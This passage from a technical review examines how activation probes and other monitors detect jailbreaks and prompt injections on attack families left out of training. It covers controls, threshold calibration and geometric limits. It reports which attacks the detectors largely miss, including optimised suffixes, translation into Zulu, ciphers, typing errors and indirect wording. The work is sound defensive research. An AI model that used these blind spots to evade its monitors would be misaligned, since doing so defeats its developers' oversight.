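The matched probe had an AUROC of 0.98 against the twins in seen applications. The same classifier scored 0.92 on the standard data, so some of the gain came from a better training method. All three probes scored about 1.00 on the usual test, so that test could not have revealed these differences.

The added examples helped more when they closely matched the attacks. Adding the twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. The twins also helped most within their own template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack templates, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% in the template it had trained on.

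#### Results on unseen applications

To test the probes on new applications, the researchers trained them on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. The tools, data and tasks were new but the attack templates were the same, so this is close to a test of a new surface without a new route. The matched probe's AUROC against clean twins was 0.92, ranging from 0.84 on Qwen3.5-9B to 0.99 on Qwen3-8B. This was hardly better than the standard probe's 0.90.

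False alarms stayed low, but the matched probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower overall in the new applications, so part of this loss comes from the threshold. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, however, the standard probe caught more of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 87% against 74%. Matched training therefore removed much of the shortcut but did not guarantee better detection in new applications.

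A twin test also can't show that a probe uses the model's understanding of the text. A word-counting classifier separated the formatted attacks from their twins with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, at least as well as the matched probe in new applications, because each attack differs from its twin only in the injected words. On plain-text attacks in new applications, the classifier reached only 0.75 to 0.78, so the activations do seem to add something there.

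### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for malicious requests respond to the harm in a request or to its wording. They trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, using activations from the last layer at the last token, and tested seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets.

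The probes caught 0 to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4% of AdvBench, both unseen malicious datasets. Wang and colleagues summarise the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, although some falls on Dolly, an unseen harmless dataset, were as small as 5 points.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. Its highest scores in those cases went disproportionately to harmless prompts, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. But training on a single malicious dataset severely limits a probe. Fomin's probe, trained on many datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was held out.

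To find the cause of this failure, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

After GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, the probes flagged at most 17.3% of them, and none in one case. The scores for harmless content therefore depended heavily on its phrasing. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of prompts on XSTest, whose safe questions use alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

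The rewording result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study has no matching test with reworded harmful prompts. These probes tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so rewording might have lowered the scores of dangerous requests just as much. The first rewrite doesn't have this weakness, since the probes kept flagging prompts that were no longer harmful. It may have produced some odd sentences, though, because the instructions told GPT-4o to use words that sound or look like the originals.

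Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines word frequencies as if the words were independent. It scored 84% to 100% on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98%. A detector can therefore score well on familiar data using little more than vocabulary and phrasing.

When asked directly, three of the language models recognised 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes' failure on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that the models represent harm differently from one dataset to another. This training method didn't produce probes that could reliably read information the models had.

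### Typing errors without a new route

A same-intent edit keeps the request and the attack the same and changes only spelling or punctuation. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi mistyped one letter in the last word and another in an earlier word, misplaced a capital, and altered the final punctuation. Not every edit fitted every message, and an average of 3.3 characters changed per message. They used ordinary cross-validation and did not hold out any dataset.

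At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe that reads the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of unedited attacks but only 85.4% of edited ones, so the share it missed rose more than fivefold. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share caught fell from 99.5% to 96.7%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

The cause seems to be where the probe reads. A typing error turned the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while the activations of two different prompts were typically 34.6° apart at the end of the message. The effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, but most of the edits fell near the end, so the probe read the activation before the effect had faded. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help, and it lost 12.5 points. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points.

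Another remedy was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message and read the activation at the end of that text. A probe retrained with the appended text caught 98.7% of edited attacks. On seven held-out datasets, with the threshold reset for each, detection rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. Local disturbances where the activation is read may therefore explain some of the gap on unfamiliar data, but most of the gap remained.

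An evaluator has to check that an edit preserves the prompt's intent. David's group used a second language model to compare the tested model's responses to 594 pairs of original and edited prompts. It classified 94.6% of the pairs as showing the same interpretation of the prompt's intent. About half of the pairs were heavily edited, with a typing error in every second word. Among the 294 pairs of malicious prompts, 27 differed in whether the tested model refused, and 15 of those changed from refusal to compliance, mostly under heavy editing. Heavy misspelling can therefore become an attack route itself, so it no longer serves as a control that changes only the writing style.

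This experiment suggests a check for held-out suffix attacks. The evaluator can add meaningless suffixes of the same length to familiar attacks, confirm that the model's behaviour doesn't change, and measure how much detection falls. If detection falls by a similar amount on the real suffix attacks, the presence of extra text at the end of the prompt would be enough to explain it.

### Longer prompts

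A change in input length can hurt a probe's performance much more. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short conversations and tested them on cyberattack requests buried in large amounts of code. They chose one threshold for each probe on separate validation data and kept it fixed.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
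| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The averaging probe fails because the surrounding code dilutes the request's score. As an invented example, suppose a 100-token request scores 5 per token and the code around it scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the ordinary prompts in this test, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for code alone. MultiMax avoids this dilution by taking the strongest signal, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to contain a strong one.

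The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so the two sets differ in more than length. But the different requests can't have been the main obstacle, because the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks after training on long prompts. The version trained on short prompts also missed only 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, although its training data included no jailbreaks. For this probe, length mattered far more than the switch to jailbreaks.

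Many-shot prompting is one route where an evaluator could easily mistake an effect of prompt length for an effect of the attack. To check for this, the evaluator can pad familiar attacks with harmless dialogues until they are as long as the many-shot prompts. If the probe misses the padded attacks about as often as the many-shot ones, length is enough to explain the misses.

### Two harmless corpora

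Fomin's dataset classifier showed that activations contain information about a prompt's source. A harmless-corpus test checks whether a harm probe's score also varies with the source. The evaluator scores two collections of harmless prompts and computes the AUROC between them. Neither collection contains an attack, so an AUROC far from 0.5 shows that the score depends on topic, style or source.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran this test on two linear probes for Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They also compared harmful prompts with matched harmless prompts from the same benchmark.

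| Comparison | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless, same benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| One harmless corpus against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |

The early-layer probe separates the two harmless corpora better than it separates harmful text from harmless text, and the researchers call it largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe does detect harm in plain requests, but its scores also differ considerably between the two harmless corpora. If an evaluator took attacks from one source and harmless prompts from another, a probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.8 without any sensitivity to attacks.

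A high value can come from a difference in topic between the two corpora rather than a fault in the probe. One harmless corpus may contain more questions about weapons or drugs, and a probe for harm might reasonably score these higher than cooking questions. Matching the topics of the two corpora would remove this ambiguity.

The same dependence affects false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts and 15% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

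### Shuffled labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset even when there is nothing to learn. Frank (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* with 24 prompts on six topics that are politically sensitive in China, each paired with a control prompt on another subject. The probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested. On Qwen3-8B, they did equally well at separating questions about food from questions about technology. They also reached 100% from the third layer onwards after Frank randomly shuffled the labels, because 48 prompts are easy to separate in 4,096 dimensions.

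All those figures come from the training data. In cross-validation, the shuffled-label probes fell to about 50%. Frank then held out one topic at a time, and probes trained on the true labels scored 93.8% to 100% at each model's best layer. His later paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), gives the range as 91% to 100%, with the null probes at chance.

The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the layers by their held-out scores. Averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers, GLM-4-9B's score fell from 94.8% to 78.8%. Each test fold also had only two to eight prompts.

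Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the prompts but leaves the activations and training procedure unchanged. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores as high as one trained on the real labels, the result comes from overfitting or a leak in the procedure. If it scores at chance, that rules out both problems but doesn't show what the original probe detected. All six sensitive topics concern China, for example, so a probe that recognised Chinese subject matter could do well on every held-out topic without representing political sensitivity.

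The shuffle has to cover the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has only 100 examples with 8,192 numbers each, and repeats everything 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

so 200 runs can't give a value below 1/201, or about 0.005.

A restricted shuffle can also control for a known surface difference. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* compares the model's behaviour on harmful and harmless prompts, and swaps labels only between prompts of similar length. In a probe test, this would preserve any link between length and label in the shuffled data. The null probes could then use length too, and the real probe would have to outperform them.

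### A minimal set of controls

Kale and Vishwanath recommend that studies of injection probes report a baseline without the model, a comparison with clean twins, and the share of successful attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm budget. A held-out-route test on intent labels needs a little more, because the attack's formatting and the writing around it may both be new:

1. Train a text-only classifier and a length-only classifier on the same folds, and give their AUROCs on the held-out route next to the probe's.
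2. For each held-out attack, build a harmless look-alike with the same wrapper, language and approximate length. Report the AUROC between the attacks and these look-alikes, and the share of look-alikes flagged.
3. Apply the new route's surface to familiar attacks, using random suffixes, padding or typing errors as appropriate. Check that the model's behaviour stays the same, and report how far detection falls.
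4. Score at least two harmless corpora with the same probe and threshold. Report the AUROC between them and the false-positive rate on each.
5. Repeat the whole fold with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer.

The second and third items address opposite errors. If a probe flags the held-out attacks and their look-alikes equally often, its apparent success comes from the wrapper. If it misses both the held-out attacks and familiar attacks with the new surface, its failure is weak evidence about the route.

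When attempts are labelled by whether they succeeded, an AUROC computed within the held-out route already holds most of the formatting fixed, because successful and failed attempts share a wrapper. The requests still differ, and a text-only baseline can show whether their wording is enough to predict which attempts succeed. The best comparison uses the same request in the same wrapper, with small random variations that sometimes lead to refusal and sometimes to compliance.

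## Ranking and thresholds on attack families absent from training

Even with good controls, a low detection rate on an unfamiliar attack has two possible explanations. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't score the attacks above harmless prompts. In a threshold failure, it does, but most of the attacks still score below the threshold for raising an alarm. Only a ranking failure is direct evidence against the coordinate, because after a threshold failure the coordinate may be sound and the threshold badly placed.

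Suppose 100 harmless prompts score 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and a monitor is allowed to flag five of them, so it flags only scores above 0.95. If every prompt from a new suffix attack scores 0.925, each one outscores 92 of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92, but the monitor misses every attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.92 would catch them all and raise the number of false alarms from five to eight. If the attack scores were spread over the same range as the harmless ones, the AUROC would be about 0.5 and no threshold would separate the attacks from the harmless prompts.

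The weaker form of the one-coordinate hypothesis allows each route its own cut-off, so threshold failures don't contradict it. These failures still matter for a working monitor, because a developer can't set a cut-off for an attack nobody has seen.

Some loss at a strict budget is normal. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow normal curves with the same spread, their means are d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false-positive budget α, the expected detection rate is

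TPR = Φ(d′ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

If attack and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 75% at a 5% false-positive rate and 50% at a 1% rate. A much lower TPR suggests that the attack scores are bunched just under the threshold, or that a few harmless prompts score unusually high.

### A probe trained on no attacks at all

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internals, using four chat models and twelve attack families. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 plain harmful requests and 800 harmless prompts, with no examples from any of the attack families. This is a stricter test than leaving out one route, because the probe can't learn from the other eleven families. The generalisation gap can't be calculated, though, because there is no score for familiar attacks.

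The table gives the probe's averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. The last column applies the normal-curve formula to the mean AUROC, and its values are only a rough guide because the families differ.

| Model | Mean AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | Normal-curve TPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 50% |
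| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 44% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% | 26% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% | 27% |

The mean AUROCs are high for a probe trained without jailbreaks, so a direction learned from plain requests carries over to many attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the probe misses most attacks. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the detection rate is about what we would expect from the AUROC, so the average shows no additional problem with the threshold.

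The 41.6% on Llama-3 was the highest average at 1% for any of the four detectors on any model. MTK, which compares prompts with a reference set, had a higher mean AUROC on Llama-3 (0.962) but caught only 17.4% at 1%. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse detector at 1%. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that most existing methods for models that take images as well as text caught almost nothing at 1%.

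All these rates count attack prompts, whether or not the model complied. When Tehabsim's group checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The study therefore tests attack recognition and gives only indirect evidence about the behaviour switch.

### One suffix attack, both kinds of failure

A detector can miss some attack families almost completely without the averages showing it. SAA, which combines a prompt template with an optimised suffix, produced both kinds of failure on Llama-3.

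| Detector | AUROC on SAA | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.090 | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 1.000 | 100.0% |

MTK's low detection rate comes from its threshold. For MTK's AUROC of 0.918, the normal-curve formula predicts a detection rate of 63%, but MTK caught one prompt in 500. On Llama-2, a tiny change in the threshold raised MTK's detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%, while false positives rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%. Nearly all the SAA scores must therefore lie in a narrow band just below the original threshold.

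The suffix seems to cause most of MTK's misses on Llama-3 and Llama-2. On the version of SAA with 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% of the attacks on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2. When the researchers deleted the suffix but kept the template, it caught 96.9% and 93.5%. On Vicuna, deleting the suffix raised detection only from 1.8% to 6.7%, so something else about the attack must cause most of the misses there.

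The linear probe's AUROC of 0.586 is a ranking failure, since its scores barely separate SAA from harmless prompts. HiddenDetect, which measures how closely activations match a refusal direction, ranks SAA below harmless prompts 91% of the time. Reversing the sign of its scores would fix this, but would push its average AUROC on the other eleven families from about 0.64 to below chance.

The linear probe did not fail on SAA in the same way on every model. It ranked SAA fairly well on Llama-2 (AUROC 0.882) and Vicuna (0.885), but at a 5% false-positive rate it caught only 0.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.968 and it caught 46.6%. Only the Llama-3 result is direct evidence against the probe's direction, and even there a different direction might have worked.

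Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so it easily detects a gibberish suffix. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models without probing activations, but its average detection rate over all twelve families was only 12% to 25%.

Other families share this problem with SAA. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. Nine pairs still did when SAA was excluded, and in eight of those, translation into Zulu was one of the missed families.

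### The same requests with and without a jailbreak

A detector may miss an attack because of the jailbreak or because the request inside it is unfamiliar. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) separated these causes by testing the same harmful requests in plain form and inside jailbreak templates. The probes read the last token of the prompt and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

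| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same requests in jailbreaks | Fall (points) | Harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 7.7 | 32.5 |

The probes also caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other datasets, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the fall. Doda argues that the fall isn't simply a threshold problem, because a lower threshold would flag even more of XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. But those extra false alarms wouldn't show that the ranking has failed. The study gives no AUROC, and ordinary harmless prompts would probably set off far fewer false alarms than XSTest does.

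The probes pass the activation through a layer of 64 numbers before classifying it. Widening this layer to 1,024 raised detection of jailbreaks on Llama from 72.2% to 78.0% but lowered it on OLMo3 from 63.6% to 55.7%. Doda also measured how much of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts lay in the directions the original probes could read. This share was 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. The expected share for a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions is 1.6%. The comparison is partly circular because missed jailbreaks are by definition prompts that these probes score low.

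A detector that uses the whole sequence of activations in the user's message provides better evidence. Doda trained one model of how activations change from token to token in plain harmful prompts and another for harmless prompts, then scored each new prompt by which model fitted it better. With no jailbreaks in training, this method caught 97.0% to 98.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of XSTest prompts. Moving the last-token probe's threshold could not have improved both figures at once, so the new score ranks these prompts better than the probe does.

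Some of the improvement may come from prompt length. Jailbreak templates are usually much longer than XSTest questions, and within XSTest the new score rose with length (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48). If the improvement is real, the last-token probes failed partly because they were applied at the wrong position, and their failure is weak evidence about whether the attacks share a detectable signal elsewhere in the prompt.

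### Why curated harmless prompts give the wrong threshold

A threshold can also fail because the harmless prompts used to set it are unlike real traffic. Tehabsim's group set one threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, and another on about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat. Both had a nominal budget of 5%. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
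|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Curated prompts therefore understate a detector's false alarms and allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks than would be possible within the false-alarm budget on real users' prompts. Of 20 combinations of detector and model, including the perplexity baseline, 19 exceeded the 5% budget on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

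Part of the cause for MTK and the linear probe is that Dolly also supplied 300 of the harmless training or reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different, but they came from the same source and received low scores. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK fewer false positives, so the small size of the calibration set doesn't explain the result.

This probably explains much of MTK's success in its original evaluation. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on Dolly and caught 95% of prompts from GCG, an optimised-suffix attack, on Llama-2. Tehabsim's group caught 92.9% of a similar set with a Dolly threshold and 42.9% with a ToxicChat threshold, although the second figure is based on only 42 prompts.

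Thresholds can fail even on an attack that was used to calibrate them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. Calibration and testing used the same attack on different tasks, and each test case had ten attempts. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget caught an unsafe attempt in only 2 of 38 cases. The threshold for a 10% budget caught one in 20 of the 38, but it also flagged a safe attempt in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

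Gao also gives the minimum number of harmless examples needed to set a threshold with a stated confidence. The strictest threshold that calibration data can supply is the highest score among m independent harmless examples. It exceeds a false-positive budget of α only if none of the m examples fall in the top share α of harmless scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability below 5% requires 59 examples for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the budget that *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses on WildChat. The guarantee holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

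An evaluator can measure how much of a failure comes from the threshold by comparing the chosen threshold with the best one in hindsight. Luo and colleagues did this for their intent score on WildJailbreak, where its AUROC was 0.850. A threshold set on harmless prompts from the original data caught 3% of the attacks, while an oracle threshold chosen using WildJailbreak itself caught 25%. A better threshold would have recovered 22 points but still missed three-quarters of the attacks. When they encoded both harmful and harmless prompts with base64 or simple letter-shifting ciphers, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.52, so no threshold could have worked.

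Even a threshold set on harmful prompts can miss most of the harmful prompts in another dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, because the probes gave those requests lower scores.

### When answered requests score below the alarm

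A coordinate can track the behaviour switch quite well and still work poorly as an alarm. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping their intent the same. Given eight tries at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Indirect wording is therefore a separate route, although it needs no jailbreak template.

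On the indirect versions, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91. At a threshold that flagged 1% of WildChat, the probe caught 67% of the harmful requests that Gemma refused but only 21% of those that Gemma answered.

Karne also measured where requests fell along a single harmfulness direction, in standard deviations above the average harmless prompt. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged about 3.1, while requests it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of bluntness. The answered requests therefore differed clearly from harmless prompts on average, but most were below the 1% alarm level of 2.1.

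The one-coordinate hypothesis predicts this order. A detector called Latent Guard bases its alarm on the same reading. Among the indirect harmful requests, 66% of those the model refused were above the detector's threshold for 1% false positives. Of those the model answered, 76% were below the threshold, so the alarm missed them. A threshold allowing 10% false positives would still have missed half of the answered requests. The 1% threshold would have predicted refusal correctly about 71% of the time, although Karne chose it for another purpose.

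### Adding the missing family to the reference set

If a detector misses a family, the obvious remedy is to give it examples. Tehabsim's group tested this with MTK, whose reference set contains 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts all the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and averages the positions of the k nearest harmless ones. If mⱼ harmful prompts come before the j-th nearest harmless one, the average is

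r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts combines the values of r from all layers into one score. With k = 10, r is 5.5 if no harmful reference prompts are closer than the nearest harmless ones. If 200 SAA-like examples were all closer than any harmless one, r would rise to 205.5, and the prompt would look highly unusual. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful prompts ahead of their nearest harmless neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did.

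The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-like examples that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful requests. They retrained the outlier detector and reset the 5% threshold each time. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over three reference sets.

| Model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-like examples | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA-like examples |
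|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 35.7 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 0.9 | 100.0 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA went from almost undetected to fully detected, while average detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and average detection of the other families fell by 32 points. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose and average detection of the other families did not fall.

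The losses suggest that adjusting a shared score for one attack family may make it worse for others. But MTK's score is not a projection on a direction, so a linear probe need not have the same trade-off. Unlike the control, the intervention also removed 200 ordinary harmful examples, and this removal, rather than the addition of SAA, may have lowered detection of the other families. The detection rates also don't show whether those families became harder to rank or only fell below the new threshold.

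The Mistral result for SAA is especially uncertain, because detection of the same SAA prompts ranged from none to all of them when only the reference prompts changed. A clearer test would add the SAA-like examples without removing any others, repeat this over many reference sets, and report the AUROC of each remaining family before and after.

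## When a held-out failure shows that one coordinate is too few

Kirch and colleagues' probes failed on unseen attacks, and they concluded that jailbreaks work through distinct mechanisms "rather than a single universal direction". Researchers who train probes to detect false statements have argued over the same inference. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call it flawed, because a probe may fail on new data even though a general direction exists, if training did not find that direction.

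### Three claims about one direction

The one-coordinate hypothesis combines three claims. The ranking claim is that successful attacks score higher than the comparison prompts along the same direction on every route. The threshold claim adds that a single cut-off along that direction classifies prompts correctly on every route. The mechanism claim is that the model uses this direction when it refuses or complies.

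The ranking claim can be true while the threshold claim is false. Suppose that, along some direction, refused role-play prompts average 0 and successful ones 3, while refused translations average 2 and successful ones 5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC within each route is 0.983. A threshold of 1.5 classifies 93% of role-play prompts correctly, but it labels 69% of refused translations as successes. The best common threshold, 2.5, averages 84% accuracy across the four groups. A good ranking doesn't solve this problem, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend treating the data used to set a threshold as part of the detector's security configuration.

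A held-out AUROC is mainly evidence about the ranking claim. The mechanism claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a probe only reads activations, and a signal in them could clearly predict compliance without causing it.

### Two routes that share a direction

Suppose activations have only two entries. The comparison prompts are harmless prompts or refused attacks, depending on the labels, and form a round cluster centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each route's attacks form a cluster of the same shape, moved away from zero by a mean shift δ. For a direction v of length one, the two clusters are v·δ apart, so the normal-curve formula from the previous section gives

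AUROC = Φ(v·δ / √2)

Route A has the shift (3, 0) and route B the shift (0, 3). A probe trained on A learns the direction (1, 0), which has an AUROC of 0.983 on A and 0.5 on B. A probe trained on B likewise has an AUROC of 0.5 on A. But the direction (1, 1), scaled to length one, separates each route from the comparison prompts by 3/√2 = 2.12, which gives an AUROC of 0.933 on both.

The held-out test fails here even though a shared direction, (1, 1), exists. More data from route A wouldn't help, because (1, 1) is worse than (1, 0) on that route, so training on A alone correctly rules it out.

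If we add route C, whose shift (−3, 0) is the opposite of A's, any direction along which A's shift is positive gives C an equally large negative shift. No linear coordinate can therefore rank both routes correctly.

| Direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), trained on A | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.017 |
| (0, 1), trained on B | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| (−1, 0), trained on C | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.983 |
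| (1, 1), trained on A and B | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.067 |

Even this conflict rules out only a projection, because the absolute value of the first entry is also a single number and has an AUROC of 0.967 on both A and C.

### When a shared direction exists

For K routes with mean shifts δ₁ to δ_K, there is a direction with positive separation on every route exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the shifts. The convex hull is the set of their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.

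If the convex hull of the shifts δₖ contains zero, some weighted average of the shifts is zero. The same weighted average of the separations v·δₖ is then zero for every direction v, so they can't all be positive. If the hull doesn't contain zero, let ξ be its closest point to zero. The direction ξ/|ξ| separates every route by at least |ξ|, and *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) proves that no other direction has a larger minimum separation. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) gives the corresponding result for regression on groups that differ, where the best guaranteed effect is zero if the corresponding hull contains zero.

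For A and B, the closest point to zero is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 2.12. Adding C puts zero halfway between A and C. Three routes can also conflict when no two are opposed. If three shifts of length 3 point 120° apart in a plane, every pair has a shared direction with an AUROC of 0.856. But the three shifts add up to zero, so no direction works for all of them, and testing routes two at a time would miss this.

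In a real model, conflicts of this exact kind should be rare. Zero can lie in the hull only if the shifts are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out, and ten or 35 shifts in 4,096 dimensions would be dependent only by coincidence. If the shifts pointed in random directions, a shared direction would always exist for up to 4,096 routes, and half the time for 8,192. Real shifts aren't random, and activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. That is still more than the number of routes in any of the held-out tests above.

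Sampling error makes a shared direction even easier to find. Suppose the shifts for A and C are exactly opposed in 4,096 dimensions, and the evaluator estimates each from 100 prompts. The random error in each estimate has a length of about √(4096/100) = 6.4, more than twice the true shift. The evaluator could find a direction that appears to separate both routes by about 4.5, with a nearly perfect AUROC on those 200 attacks but an AUROC of about 0.5 on new prompts. A direction that fits every route is therefore weak evidence unless it also separates prompts that weren't used to choose it.

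### The cost of sharing

Suppose K routes have shifts of length 3, all at right angles to each other. The point of the hull closest to zero is then the plain average of the shifts, and the best separation that all the routes can share is 3/√K. The table gives the results in the Gaussian model.

| Routes sharing the direction | Separation | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
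| 2 | 2.12 | 0.933 | 42% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.664 | 4% |

With nine routes, one direction still ranks every route better than chance, so the ranking claim is true in a weak sense. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor using it would catch 9% of attacks, while a detector using a route's own direction would catch 75%. This comparison slightly favours separate detectors, because nine of them would have to share the 1% false-positive rate. At about 0.11% each, they would catch 48% of attacks, still five times as many as the shared direction.

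The cost is smaller if the shifts overlap. If every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), the best shared separation is

3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.25 and nine routes, the separation is 1.73, which raises the AUROC to 0.890 and the detection rate to 28%. At this ρ, the separation never falls below 1.5, however many routes there are. A modest common component therefore matters much more than the mere existence of a shared direction.

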